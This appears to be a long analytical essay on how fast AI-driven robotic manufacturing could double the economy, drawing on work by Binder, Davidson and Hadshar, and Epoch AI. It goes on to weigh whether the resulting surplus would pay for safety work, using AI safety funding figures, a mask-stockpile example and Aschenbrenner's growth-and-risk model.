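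The two methods are not fully independent, since both rely on today's prices and both need a correction for building factories quickly. Davidson and Hadshar are also not entirely consistent about the doubling time. They give it as "on the order of a year" in their main text, but end their appendix with "a few years" for the real world.

### How learning could shorten the doubling time

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. An experience curve describes how many times production must double before the cost halves. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy, and 3 for the economy as a whole. They expect the number of robots to double between 1 and 5 times before robots become half as expensive and therefore multiply twice as fast.

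Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The stock therefore grows to 512 times its original size in 5.25 years. Without learning, this would take nine years. If the pattern continued, the stock would become infinite after six years, so physical limits would have to end the pattern before then.

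Davidson and Hadshar estimate those limits from the supply of sunlight. If robots used 5% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, about as much as a human body, the planet could power 100 trillion of them. Reaching that number from 100,000 robots would take about 30 doublings. Over those doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to six days if it halved after every five doublings, and to nine hours if it halved after every three. If it halved after every doubling, it would fall to 0.03 seconds, too short for a robot to move a part across a workbench.

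Because these results vary so widely, comparisons with living things are probably more useful. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest that machines complex enough to rebuild an industrial economy could double in days or weeks at best. But the comparison doesn't establish that steelworks could multiply this quickly, because flies and rats grow from food that is already rich in energy and useful chemicals, while an industrial economy has to make its own materials from ore.

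Applying an experience curve for robots to the whole economy is also a problem. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making robots and computing free shortens the doubling time only from 1.2 years to 1.1. For a much shorter doubling time, mines, power stations and machine tools would also have to become cheaper to build. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slow progress in any of these could hold back the rest.

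### Counting every industry

A machine shop cannot double its output for long unless its suppliers also grow. Take an invented economy in which making $100 of machines a year requires $100 worth of machines in the shop and $40 of steel. The steelworks needs $80 worth of machines to make that steel. In all, $180 of machines make $100 of new ones each year. If a tenth of the machines wear out, growth is

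100/180 − 0.10 = 0.46 a year,

and the economy doubles in 18 months. Leaving out the steelworks would give a growth rate of 0.9 and a doubling time of only nine months.

Binder does this for the whole American economy with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The most recent detailed American tables cover 2017 and 402 industries, and Binder's technical calculation uses 398 of them. In matrix form, the balance is

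x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c.

Here x lists the output of every industry. A gives the materials that each industry uses per dollar of output, D its replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings it needs. Consumption is c. If c is zero and every industry grows at the same rate g, the equation becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx,

where I is the identity matrix. Solving it gives the fastest growth rate that the economy can sustain, together with the mix of industries that achieves it. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying constructor, also worked out how to find this rate.

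Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He assumes that it can control robots, but he assumes no other new technology. A humanoid body costs $30,000 in his central case, and each task uses as much computing as the human brain does, by one estimate. The table shows how the doubling time changes as he adds each cost to the ones above it.

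| Cost added | Plants run as now | Staffed day and night | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

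The middle column still includes time for maintenance and cooling, so it is more realistic than the last column. Tables for other rich countries give similar results, which suggests the yearly doubling is not unique to the United States. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much and plants ran as they do now, the economy would double in 2.1 years.

Consumption affects the doubling time more than any of the technical costs. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half of its output, apparently measured after replacing worn-out equipment, would double every 20 months. In the formula above, s is instead a share of all output, so halving it more than doubles the doubling time.

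Binder considers his yearly doubling conservative because it assumes production methods from 2017, which suit expensive human workers. An economy of robots would not need most offices. It could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the money could double in one. He finds that some older methods would allow faster growth. A steel mill from 1947, for example, used more workers but less machinery. With such changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, though he calls these adjustments a "grab bag" with many uncertainties. Feynman's five-week doubling time for the Autofac also depends on shrinking the machines.

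Construction delays limit how much these improvements can achieve. If machines can produce their own value in a year but each new one takes six months to install, the growth rate satisfies r = e^(−0.5r), which gives 0.70 per year and a doubling time of 12 months. Making the machines twice as productive changes the equation to r = 2e^(−0.5r), which raises the growth rate to only 1.13 and shortens the doubling time to seven months, rather than halving it to six.

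### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The yearly doubling applies to an economy with a very different mix of industries from today's. Machinery is about 1% of American output now and would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy, while construction would rise from 5% to about 20%. There would be very few shops or restaurants.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from one mix to the other, using 71 broader industries and holding consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity grows most slowly, since every industry uses it and power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder therefore treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. If every plant runs day and night, electricity output takes 2.4 years to double. With half of output reinvested and an average construction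 delay of six months, it takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

A larger initial investment speeds up growth less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into an automated sector, and in about 12 years if they put in only 0.1%. Most of the automated sector's growth comes from its own output, so a larger initial investment only lets it skip a few early doublings.

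These estimates of how long the transition would take are optimistic. In the model, a planner always makes the best investment for growth, and robots can replace workers in every industry from the first day. A real transition would involve failed projects, robots that work in some industries before others, and investors who disagree about what to build. But Binder notes that by the time AGI arrives, firms may already have built many of the robots and machine tools that the model lacks at the start, which would shorten the transition.

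### How many robots people could build

Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, start from current robot production in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but from a very small base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Output of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, was doubling only about every eight years.

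To estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became much more useful, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the wartime surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, so its doubling time fell from 37 months to eight. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but the industry took four years to build despite enormous government spending.

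New robot factories would also take months or years to build. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although converting a car factory can take six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory floor, assuming a factory could make about 6,000 robots a year in the space where the American firm Agility Robotics now makes 150 to 500.

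The scarcest components are reducers, gearboxes that slow a motor down and give it enough force to move a limb. The humanoid in the estimate needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, among others. World output is about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type limits production to

3,000,000/6 = 2,000,000/4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

That is about 30 times the number built in 2025, and building that many would leave none of these reducers for other uses. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But manufacturers can expand supply without the clean rooms that chip plants need, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times.

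80,000 Hours suggests a far larger figure for robot production: the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year. The reducer figures show why a factory's floor space and workforce are a poor guide to how much of a different product it could make. A converted car plant could not finish any robots without parts that the car industry does not use in such numbers.

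Denain and Rivière then assume that demand surges at the end of 2027, when humanoid production has reached about 200,000 a year. They consider an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer supply grows quickly, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These estimates are lower than the 10 to 30 million that wartime growth rates alone would give, because building factories would take up much of 2028.

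### Why the estimates differ

To go from 200,000 robots a year to between 1.5 and 3 million in three years, production would have to double about every nine to 12 months. Binder's yearly doubling is about as fast but applies to a much larger quantity. At $30,000 each, three million robots would cost $90 billion, less than a tenth of one per cent of the world's yearly output, so robot production could double many times before the economy grew noticeably faster.

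The estimates also assume different degrees of automation. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories throughout their forecast, and they leave out robots that build robots. The calculations by Binder and by Davidson and Hadshar start after machines have taken over all the physical work.

| What doubles | Who does the work | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output of humanoid robots, 2027–2030 | People | 9 to 12 months |
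| Electricity output, starting from today's economy | Robots in every industry | About 4 years, then about 2 |
| Robots and other machines, using current technology | Robots directed by AI | About 1 year |
| An economy already rebuilt for growth | Robots in every industry | About 1 year, under 2 with delays |

The estimates could therefore all be right, each for a different period. Binder finds his forecast broadly similar to Epoch's, since his model passes 20 million robots in about its fourth year. However, he uses Epoch's figure of 5 to 15 million a year, which assumes a strong surge in demand. At the 1.5 to 3 million a year that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, the first few years would fall well behind his schedule.

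80,000 Hours reports that in another Epoch model, a standard growth model, total output rises by 30% a year and doubles in 2.6 years if general-purpose robots cost less than $10,000. This is slower than Binder's result but about ten times the current growth rate of rich countries.

### Tasks that resist automation

Some tasks may still need people after robots can do most work. Binder argues that workers whose jobs are automated could do these tasks. If people must handle one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years, and he expects the remaining tasks to be automated by then.

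This works only if most people can learn the remaining tasks. Suppose those tasks take up 5% of working time but only 10% of workers have the necessary skills. Production can then double once before skilled workers run short. Training more specialists would help, but training an engineer to maintain chip-making equipment could take longer than several doublings of the economy.

Chips could cause a similar shortage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling every year, because the industry is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder doubted this because chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, but he had not studied the problem in detail and accepted that it might not be visible in his tables if chips were grouped into a larger industry. A part can be hard to replace even if it makes up a small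 share of total cost. Reducers are also a small part of the economy, and his 71-industry model could not detect a shortage of them because it treats all machinery as one industry.

Such shortages are more likely to delay growth than to prevent it, because high prices encourage suppliers to expand and engineers to design around the missing part. But delays matter more when everything else doubles each year. If the supply of a part met demand at first but doubled only every two years, it would meet just an eighth of demand after six years, unless designers learned to use less of it.

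### Minerals and energy

Doubling all the buildings and machines in the world would require about as much copper as people have mined in all of history, because nearly all of that copper is still in use. Miners would have to turn to poorer ore. The ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper on average. Binder estimates that the poorest ore in use would contain about 0.37% after the economy doubled, and 0.15% after it grew tenfold. At 0.15%, mining each tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment as it does now.

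This hardly slows his economy, because mining is a small part of it. Even if mines for copper and similar metals needed 20 times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, and iron and aluminium ores are abundant. The argument is weaker beyond a tenfold expansion. At copper concentrations below about 0.1%, much of the metal is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy that doubled every year would grow tenfold in just over three years, so it would soon have to find substitutes.

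Energy has a larger effect. Building enough machines and structures for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on this scale would be disastrous for the climate. At the costs Binder projects for 2030, an economy would double in 1.4 years on nuclear power, or 1.5 years on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. It would double in 0.9 years on fossil fuels if they never ran short.

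A reader objected that four hours of storage is not enough for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed. Factories would have to buy more batteries, stop at night or use another source of power. Stopping at night would lose much of the benefit of round-the-clock production. At today's costs, Binder puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than to one. Energy constraints could therefore make doubling take roughly twice as long, but they don't slow growth to its present rate in any of his calculations.

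### Regulation, demand and slow adoption

All of these calculations describe what machines could do if their owners wanted rapid growth and governments allowed it. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, likewise said that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has provided little evidence about how likely it is.

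Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely. If one American state restricted robots, firms would build in the next one, and if the United States did so, China would gain a much larger industrial base. Even if those two countries agreed on a ban, they would have to prevent everyone else from acquiring the technology. This is a reasonable argument against relying on a ban by one government, but it doesn't show that ordinary rules would have little effect. Robots still need land, power lines and mines, which local authorities can delay.

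The size of that effect depends on when the delay comes. If every building takes two extra years after the owner has paid for the materials, Binder's doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.4. Waiting for a permit before buying anything slows growth less, because firms can apply years ahead. But an economy that doubles every year needs twice as many permits every year, and human officials could not keep up for long without simpler rules or help from AI.

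Slow adoption would also postpone rapid growth. Binder considers a delay of a few years minor compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread faster than most technologies, because firms could assign them tasks much as they would new employees. That seems more likely for office work than for factories, where owners would have to install robots and redesign production lines. 80,000 Hours describes a view, common among economists, that the acceleration would be slower, taking 5 to 20 years.

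Some critics expect a much smaller acceleration. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that AI will speed up economic growth but disagrees with forecasts of explosive growth by "orders of magnitude". It criticises the growth theory behind those forecasts. Binder's calculation relies less on such theory because it uses measured purchases of steel, power and machinery, but it still assumes that machines can replace every worker that production needs.

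Demand is another possible limit. Several readers asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubled every year, especially if most people had lost their wages. The owners of an automated economy can buy its output themselves for as long as they want to expand, but they need a reason to expand. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's present output. Ordinary consumption could therefore justify three or four doublings if people had the money to pay for it. Growth beyond that would depend on new kinds of consumption, owners who wanted to build for the sake of building, or competition between companies and states.

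## The argument that surplus output would pay for safety

An economy several times as large as today's could spend much more on protection against catastrophes. This is the main reason to think self-replicating manufacturing would make humanity safer.

The hope behind this argument is decades old. Freitas and Merkle quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" whose offspring would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities, power stations and spaceships. Dyson thought that such machines could quickly solve the purely economic problems of rich and poor countries if used wisely, but could cause ecological disaster just as quickly if used unwisely. He also expected new problems to replace the economic ones.

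In *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, a proposal for a self-assembling robot arm, Algernoq wrote that more robots could bring the growth needed to solve many urgent problems. The example was ageing rather than existential risk. Average lifespans rise by about one year per decade, so if medicine advanced ten times as fast, they would rise by a year every year and science would keep up with ageing. Algernoq assumed that progress is proportional to funding, and called this assumption naive. On that basis, medical research would need about ten times its present budget, or $5 trillion a year, and the simplest way to afford it would be to have ten times as many machines per person.

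The sum was about 30% of American output at the time, but would be 3% of the output of an economy ten times as large. However, ten times as many machines would multiply output by only about 2.5 in the textbook model with a 40% capital share, unless the machines also replaced workers.

To turn this hope into an argument about existential risk, one needs four premises:

1. Automation creates a large surplus, meaning output left over after consumption, replacement of worn-out machines and reinvestment in growth.
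2. The owners of the surplus spend part of it on safety work.
3. Safety work is short of things that machines can supply.
4. The results arrive before the dangers do.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%.

### Growth uses up the surplus

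The fastest growth rates require owners to reinvest everything, which leaves no surplus at all. If American manufacturers put a tenth of output into safety work instead, their growth would fall from 40% a year to

0.9 × 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.352 a year,

and the doubling time would rise from 1.7 years to 2.0. That is a small price, but owners who care about safety may still prefer to wait, because a larger economy could pay for more safety work later.

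Suppose one owner spends a tenth of output on safety from the start, and another reinvests everything for five years before doing the same. The second owner's yearly safety budget is 27% larger than the first's by then, but the second owner's total safety spending doesn't catch up until about nine years after the start. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the danger is further away than that. An owner who waits can also repeat the same reasoning every year and never start spending on safety.

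Large technology companies already show that a business can invest more than it earns. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. Such a company is growing quickly but has no cash left over, although its owners may still become rich enough to give money away.

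### How much of today's boom goes to safety

The AI boom is a rough test of whether growth pays for safety. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 to $740 billion for data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports, citing the New York Times, that most of the money goes to AI and some to things like warehouses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI across all companies at close to $1 trillion a year.

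Nobody appears to publish a reliable total for spending on AI safety research that includes companies and governments. The best available substitute is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists the main philanthropic funders. Its figures add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. The four companies plan to spend about 400 times the 2026 figure.

The $1.8 billion is uncertain. The compiler describes many of the numbers as best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The total covers training and policy work as well as research, but leaves out government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the safety teams inside AI companies. If companies and governments together spent five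 times as much as the donors, the four companies' capital spending would still be almost 70 times the combined safety spending of all three groups.

The trend in donations is more encouraging than their level. Expected donations more than tripled in one year, while the companies' capital spending took two years to nearly triple. Some of the new money comes directly from the growth of AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and the compiler expects it to give about $250 million in 2026.

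But this growth depends on very few people. Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

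Future donations could be far larger. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate that philanthropists hold roughly $370 billion in assets, which could support $37 to $100 billion of giving a year. The amount that reaches AI safety depends on how quickly donors can sell their shares, how much they pay out each year and which causes they choose. Five percent of the lower figure would be about $1.9 billion, close to what donors already expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

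In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones uses an economic model and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers. For the United States, this would be about $300 billion, more than 150 times the expected donations.

Growth seems to increase spending on safety, but the share spent on safety is tiny, and growth itself does not make it larger. This fits Bostrom's point that markets may supply too little of a public good. The share would also depend on who owned the surplus, and those owners might not resemble today's donors.

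### What factories can supply

More money improves safety only if it can buy what safety work lacks. Factories can make a lot of protective equipment, but every kind of protection also needs something they cannot produce.

| Protection | What factories can supply | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Against pandemics | Respirators, air filters, vaccine plants | Vaccine designs, trials, public trust |
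| Against failed harvests | Grain stores, greenhouses | Spare harvests, agreements to share food |
| Shelters | Concrete, air and water systems | Trained people willing to live in them |
| Early warning | Sensors, DNA sequencers | Specialists to interpret a signal, officials who act on it |
| Control of AI systems | Chips, electricity | Theory, skilled judgement |
| Arms treaties | Inspection instruments | Trust between governments |

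Through much of 2021, countries could not get enough doses of Covid-19 vaccine, and more factories would have saved lives. In late 2020, however, the delay was in testing and approval, which more factories would not have shortened. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid technological progress would cause, gives the example of a meeting that American regulators needed to hold before authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. It took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

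Building up food reserves takes land as well as machines. A person needs roughly 220 kilograms of grain to live on for a year, so a year's reserve for 8.2 billion people would be 1.8 billion tonnes, more than half of the world's annual cereal harvest. Machines could build the silos in months, but filling them would take about 12 years if countries set aside 5% of each harvest. Greenhouses or factory-made food could shorten this, though at a much higher cost per meal.

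Computing hardware is the most useful thing that factories make for research on controlling AI. Academic researchers often have too little of it to study the largest models. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* reports that the chipmaker has promised British researchers $50 million worth of computing a year for five years, for work on AI agents, the security of large models and the safety of robots. That will probably make a real difference to the laboratories that receive it, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend about $50 million on capital projects every 37 minutes. Doubling the world's output of chips would double the supply for AI developers as well as for safety researchers, unless somebody deliberately changed each group's share.

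The number of skilled people is harder to increase. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people working on safety at the leading AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. If there were still 620 technical researchers in 2026, the donations expected that year would come to $2.9 million per researcher. Much of the money pays for other things, and some of it trains new researchers, but the figure suggests that experienced people may already be scarcer than funds in this field.

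AI could eventually supply the skilled labour too. All the estimates of very fast industrial growth assume AI that can do most human jobs, and such AI could presumably do research as well. This supports the case for AI more than the case for factories, because the AI could start doing research as soon as the software existed, years before robots had multiplied the economy. People would also have to decide whether to trust an AI system's conclusions about how to control AI systems, which factories can't do for them.

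One of Algernoq's readers argued that someone who owns a smartphone may be better off with fewer machines, because it does the work of a street map, camera, radio, alarm clock and many other devices. Similarly, safety work often needs a better design before it needs more copies. Mass production helps with air filters, which are useful as soon as they are made, but making a million copies of a flawed method for controlling AI would not make it work any better.

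### Respirators for everyone

Of the defences in the table, respirators depend the least on new research. Suppose every person in the world were to receive one reusable rubber mask with replaceable filters, which would protect the wearer against most airborne germs. At $30 each, roughly the retail price of a basic model, the cost would be

8.2 billion × $30 = $246 billion.

This is about 0.2% of the world's yearly output and a third of what the four technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. Materials would not be a problem, because the masks would weigh 1.6 million tonnes at 200 grams each, and the world makes more than 400 million tonnes of plastic a year.

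The price leaves out storage, spare filters and distribution. These could easily double the total, but it would still be less than half a per cent of one year's output. Masks work only if they fit and people wear them, and standard models do not fit small children.

The time depends on how many factories the buyers can build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the construction time for high-tech factories at one to three years, not counting permits. Assume that mask factories take 18 months to build and that the first set can make two billion masks a year. The time until everyone has one is then

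1.5 + 8.2/2 = 5.6 years.

Ten times as many factories would shorten this to 1.9 years. A hundred times as many would shorten it only to just under 1.6, because almost all of the remaining time is construction. Large productive capacity would therefore help most if it existed before the emergency and its owners could switch it to making masks. General-purpose machines would be well suited to such a switch.

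The example supports the surplus argument because cheaper production reduces the number of people who have to care about safety. If automation lowered the price of a mask to $3, the whole programme would cost $25 billion, and a few governments could pay for it without anyone else's agreement. But the example also weakens the argument, because the world could afford the masks at today's prices and has not bought them. The United States gave out much of its national reserve of respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when Covid-19 arrived. Congress and successive administrations had the money during those ten years but spent it on other things.

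### Ten times the budget, three times the pace

Another reader of Algernoq's post objected to the assumption that ten times the money buys ten times the progress. The reader thought that medical research would be lucky to get a speed-up of 2.5 to 5 times, and that no amount of funding could hurry some steps. Algernoq replied that nobody really knows the value of current research. A much larger budget might produce more than a tenfold gain by attracting very productive people from better-paid industries, though Algernoq considered this very unlikely.

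In a simple model of diminishing returns, the pace of progress grows as the square root of resources, so ten times the resources gives about 3.2 times the pace. Whether this makes people safer depends on how much sooner the same growth brings the danger.

Suppose that protection against some danger needs 30 years of work at today's pace and that, without rapid growth, the danger would arrive in 20 years, ten years before the protection is ready. If ten times the budget speeds up the work by a factor of about 3.2, the work takes about 9.5 years. If growth also halves the time until the danger arrives, to ten years, the protection is ready just in time. If growth cuts that time to a fifth, the danger arrives in four years, when less than half of the work is done. That is worse than no growth, because two-thirds of the work would be done after 20 years at today's pace.

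Even in the favourable case, protection can come too late if the budget grows gradually. If the budget doubles every year until it reaches ten times its original size, that growth takes 3.3 years and the work takes 10.8 years in total. The protection is then ready about ten months after the danger arrives.

The square root is only an illustration, and other assumptions give quite different answers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this equation for technological progress in general:

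Ȧ/A = α(C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75 × A^(−2.4).

The left side is the rate at which technology improves. C is the amount of thinking that goes into research, P is the amount of physical labour and equipment, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponents 0.7 and 0.3 come from the share of research spending that pays for labour, about 70%. If factories multiply P by ten and nothing else changes, the rate rises by a factor of 10^(0.3 × 0.75), or about 1.7. To double the rate with equipment alone, researchers would need about 22 times as much. If AI also multiplies C by ten, the rate rises by a factor of 10^0.75, or about 5.6.

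| What ten times the resources means | Pace of safety work | Danger comes 2 times sooner | Danger comes 5 times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the equipment only | 1.7 times | Growth hurts | Growth hurts |
| Square-root returns | 3.2 times | Growth helps | Growth hurts |
| Ten times the equipment and the thinking | 5.6 times | Growth helps | Growth helps slightly |
| Proportional returns | 10 times | Growth helps | Growth helps |

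The first row, the pure case for factories, is the least favourable. The equation is a rough guide, since its exponents describe technology as a whole and safety research may behave differently. A young field may have easier discoveries left to make, which would give better returns at first. The last factor, A^(−2.4), lowers returns as the field matures. Each time the level of technology doubles, the pace falls by a factor of about 5 if resources stay fixed, and keeping the pace steady takes about nine times as much of both inputs.

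The table applies to research. For goods that are already designed, such as respirators, returns can stay nearly proportional to the resources spent until construction or delivery becomes the limit. The surplus argument is therefore stronger for equipment than for research.

The argument is also stronger for dangers whose timing does not depend on the economy. Factories do not make an asteroid or a volcanic eruption come sooner, so any faster preparation is a gain. But most people who study existential risk think the larger dangers come from human technology. More factories and power stations would provide more chips and electricity, which AI developers could use to train more capable systems earlier. Whether faster growth helps or hurts safety depends on how much sooner it would bring such dangers, which nobody has measured.

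### The spacecraft argument

In 2014 a forum writer made a different argument, that merely designing a self-replicating spacecraft would lower existential risk, even if nobody spent any surplus on protection.

A civilisation that could send out self-replicating spacecraft would have strong reasons to do so, because other star systems hold enormous resources. Astronomers see no sign of such craft, so something seems to stop matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads between the stars. This obstacle is known as the Great Filter. It may lie in our past, if life or intelligence almost never evolves, or in our future, if civilisations like ours almost always destroy themselves. A workable self-replicating spacecraft would suggest that humanity had already passed the filter, and that extinction was therefore less likely than people feared.

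The proposal drew a comparison with asteroids. Astronomers removed one of the most cited threats to humanity by mapping the large asteroids and finding that none was due to hit the Earth soon, so none had to be deflected.

Critics replied that a design would change our estimate of the risk but not the risk itself. Designing a spacecraft does not dismantle nuclear weapons or make an engineered virus less deadly. Completing the asteroid survey did not by itself make the Earth safer either. The survey was valuable because people could act on the results, for example by preparing to deflect an asteroid if they found one on course for Earth, or by spending the money on something else if they did not. Misplaced reassurance could even raise the risk by making people less careful.

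A convincing design for a self-replicating spacecraft might not lower the estimated risk either. Suppose someone trying to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations gives a 40% chance that life is extremely rare, a 40% chance that such spacecraft are impossible, and a 20% chance that civilisations destroy themselves after they learn to design them but before they launch them. The design rules out the second explanation, and the remaining probabilities rise in proportion, to 67% for rare life and 33% for self-destruction. The future now looks more dangerous because the design has removed a harmless explanation.

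Launching the spacecraft would be stronger evidence, and settling people around other stars could lower the real risk, since a catastrophe on Earth would no longer kill everyone. But that benefit would come from the settlements rather than from the ability to build spacecraft. Similarly, the ability to build machines quickly improves safety only if its owners use it for that purpose, such as to make masks that people wear or to support research that researchers finish in time.

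## Economic models of growth and existential risk

Several economists have argued that people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer, and have built models to find out whether this happens quickly enough for humanity to survive. Faster growth lowers the total risk in some models but makes no difference or raises it in others, depending mainly on where the danger comes from and how soon people respond to it.

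### Why richer people give up more for safety

As people get richer, they gain less from additional consumption, just as a twentieth coat is worth less to its owner than a second. But they enjoy an extra year of life at least as much as poorer people do, so staying alive becomes more valuable relative to consuming more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that rich countries' growing use of health care fits this pattern.

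Economists use a number, γ, for how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and call it the curvature of utility. An extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C, so doubling consumption halves the value of a dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it by three-quarters if γ is 2. Well-being in one year is then

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

or ln C if γ = 1. On this scale death has a value of zero, and C = 1 is the level of consumption at which life is barely worth living.

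Dividing u(C) by C × C^(−γ) gives the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Estimates for the United States are around 4 or 5. If the value starts at 4, the effect of a tenfold rise in consumption depends strongly on γ.

| γ | Value of a year of life now | After consumption rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years of consumption | 6.3 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 49 |

With γ = 1.5, a person would now give up about 4% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year. After becoming ten times as rich, the same person would give up about 15%. If γ is below 1, the value of a year of life cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) years of consumption, so additional wealth eventually adds little to it.

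Most estimates of γ, based on asset prices and how much people choose to work, are above 1. They come from ordinary changes in income, so they are weak evidence about what people would do if they became a hundred times as rich.

### Aschenbrenner's model

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built a model of economic growth around this idea. Its central equation gives the hazard rate δ, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe if none has happened yet:

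δ = δ̄ C^ε H^(−β).

C is the world's total consumption. H is its total supply of safety goods, which range from laboratory containment to better locks on nuclear weapons. The exponents ε and β set how strongly C and H affect the risk, and δ̄ is a constant.

Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year, and consumption and safety goods both grow tenfold. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, the values in Aschenbrenner's own simulation, the hazard becomes

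0.1% × 10^0.4 / 10^0.3 = 0.126%.

If the exponents are the other way round, it becomes

0.1% × 10^0.3 / 10^0.4 = 0.079%.

The same growth therefore raises the risk by about a quarter or lowers it by about a fifth. When consumption has the larger exponent, spending a constant share of output on safety does not stop the hazard from rising. To keep the hazard at 0.1% in the first case, safety goods would have to grow 22-fold while consumption grew tenfold.

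Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β, because risk seems to have risen over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has grown from almost nothing. But he found no good data on that share, and nobody has measured the exponents.

In the full model, society divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety. The outcome depends on the exponents, on γ, and on whether society can change this division.

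| Exponents | Fixed share for safety | Best share, γ of 1 or less | Best share, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Risk falls towards zero | Risk falls towards zero | Risk falls towards zero |
| ε moderately above β | Risk grows without limit | Risk settles at a constant level | Risk rises, then falls towards zero |
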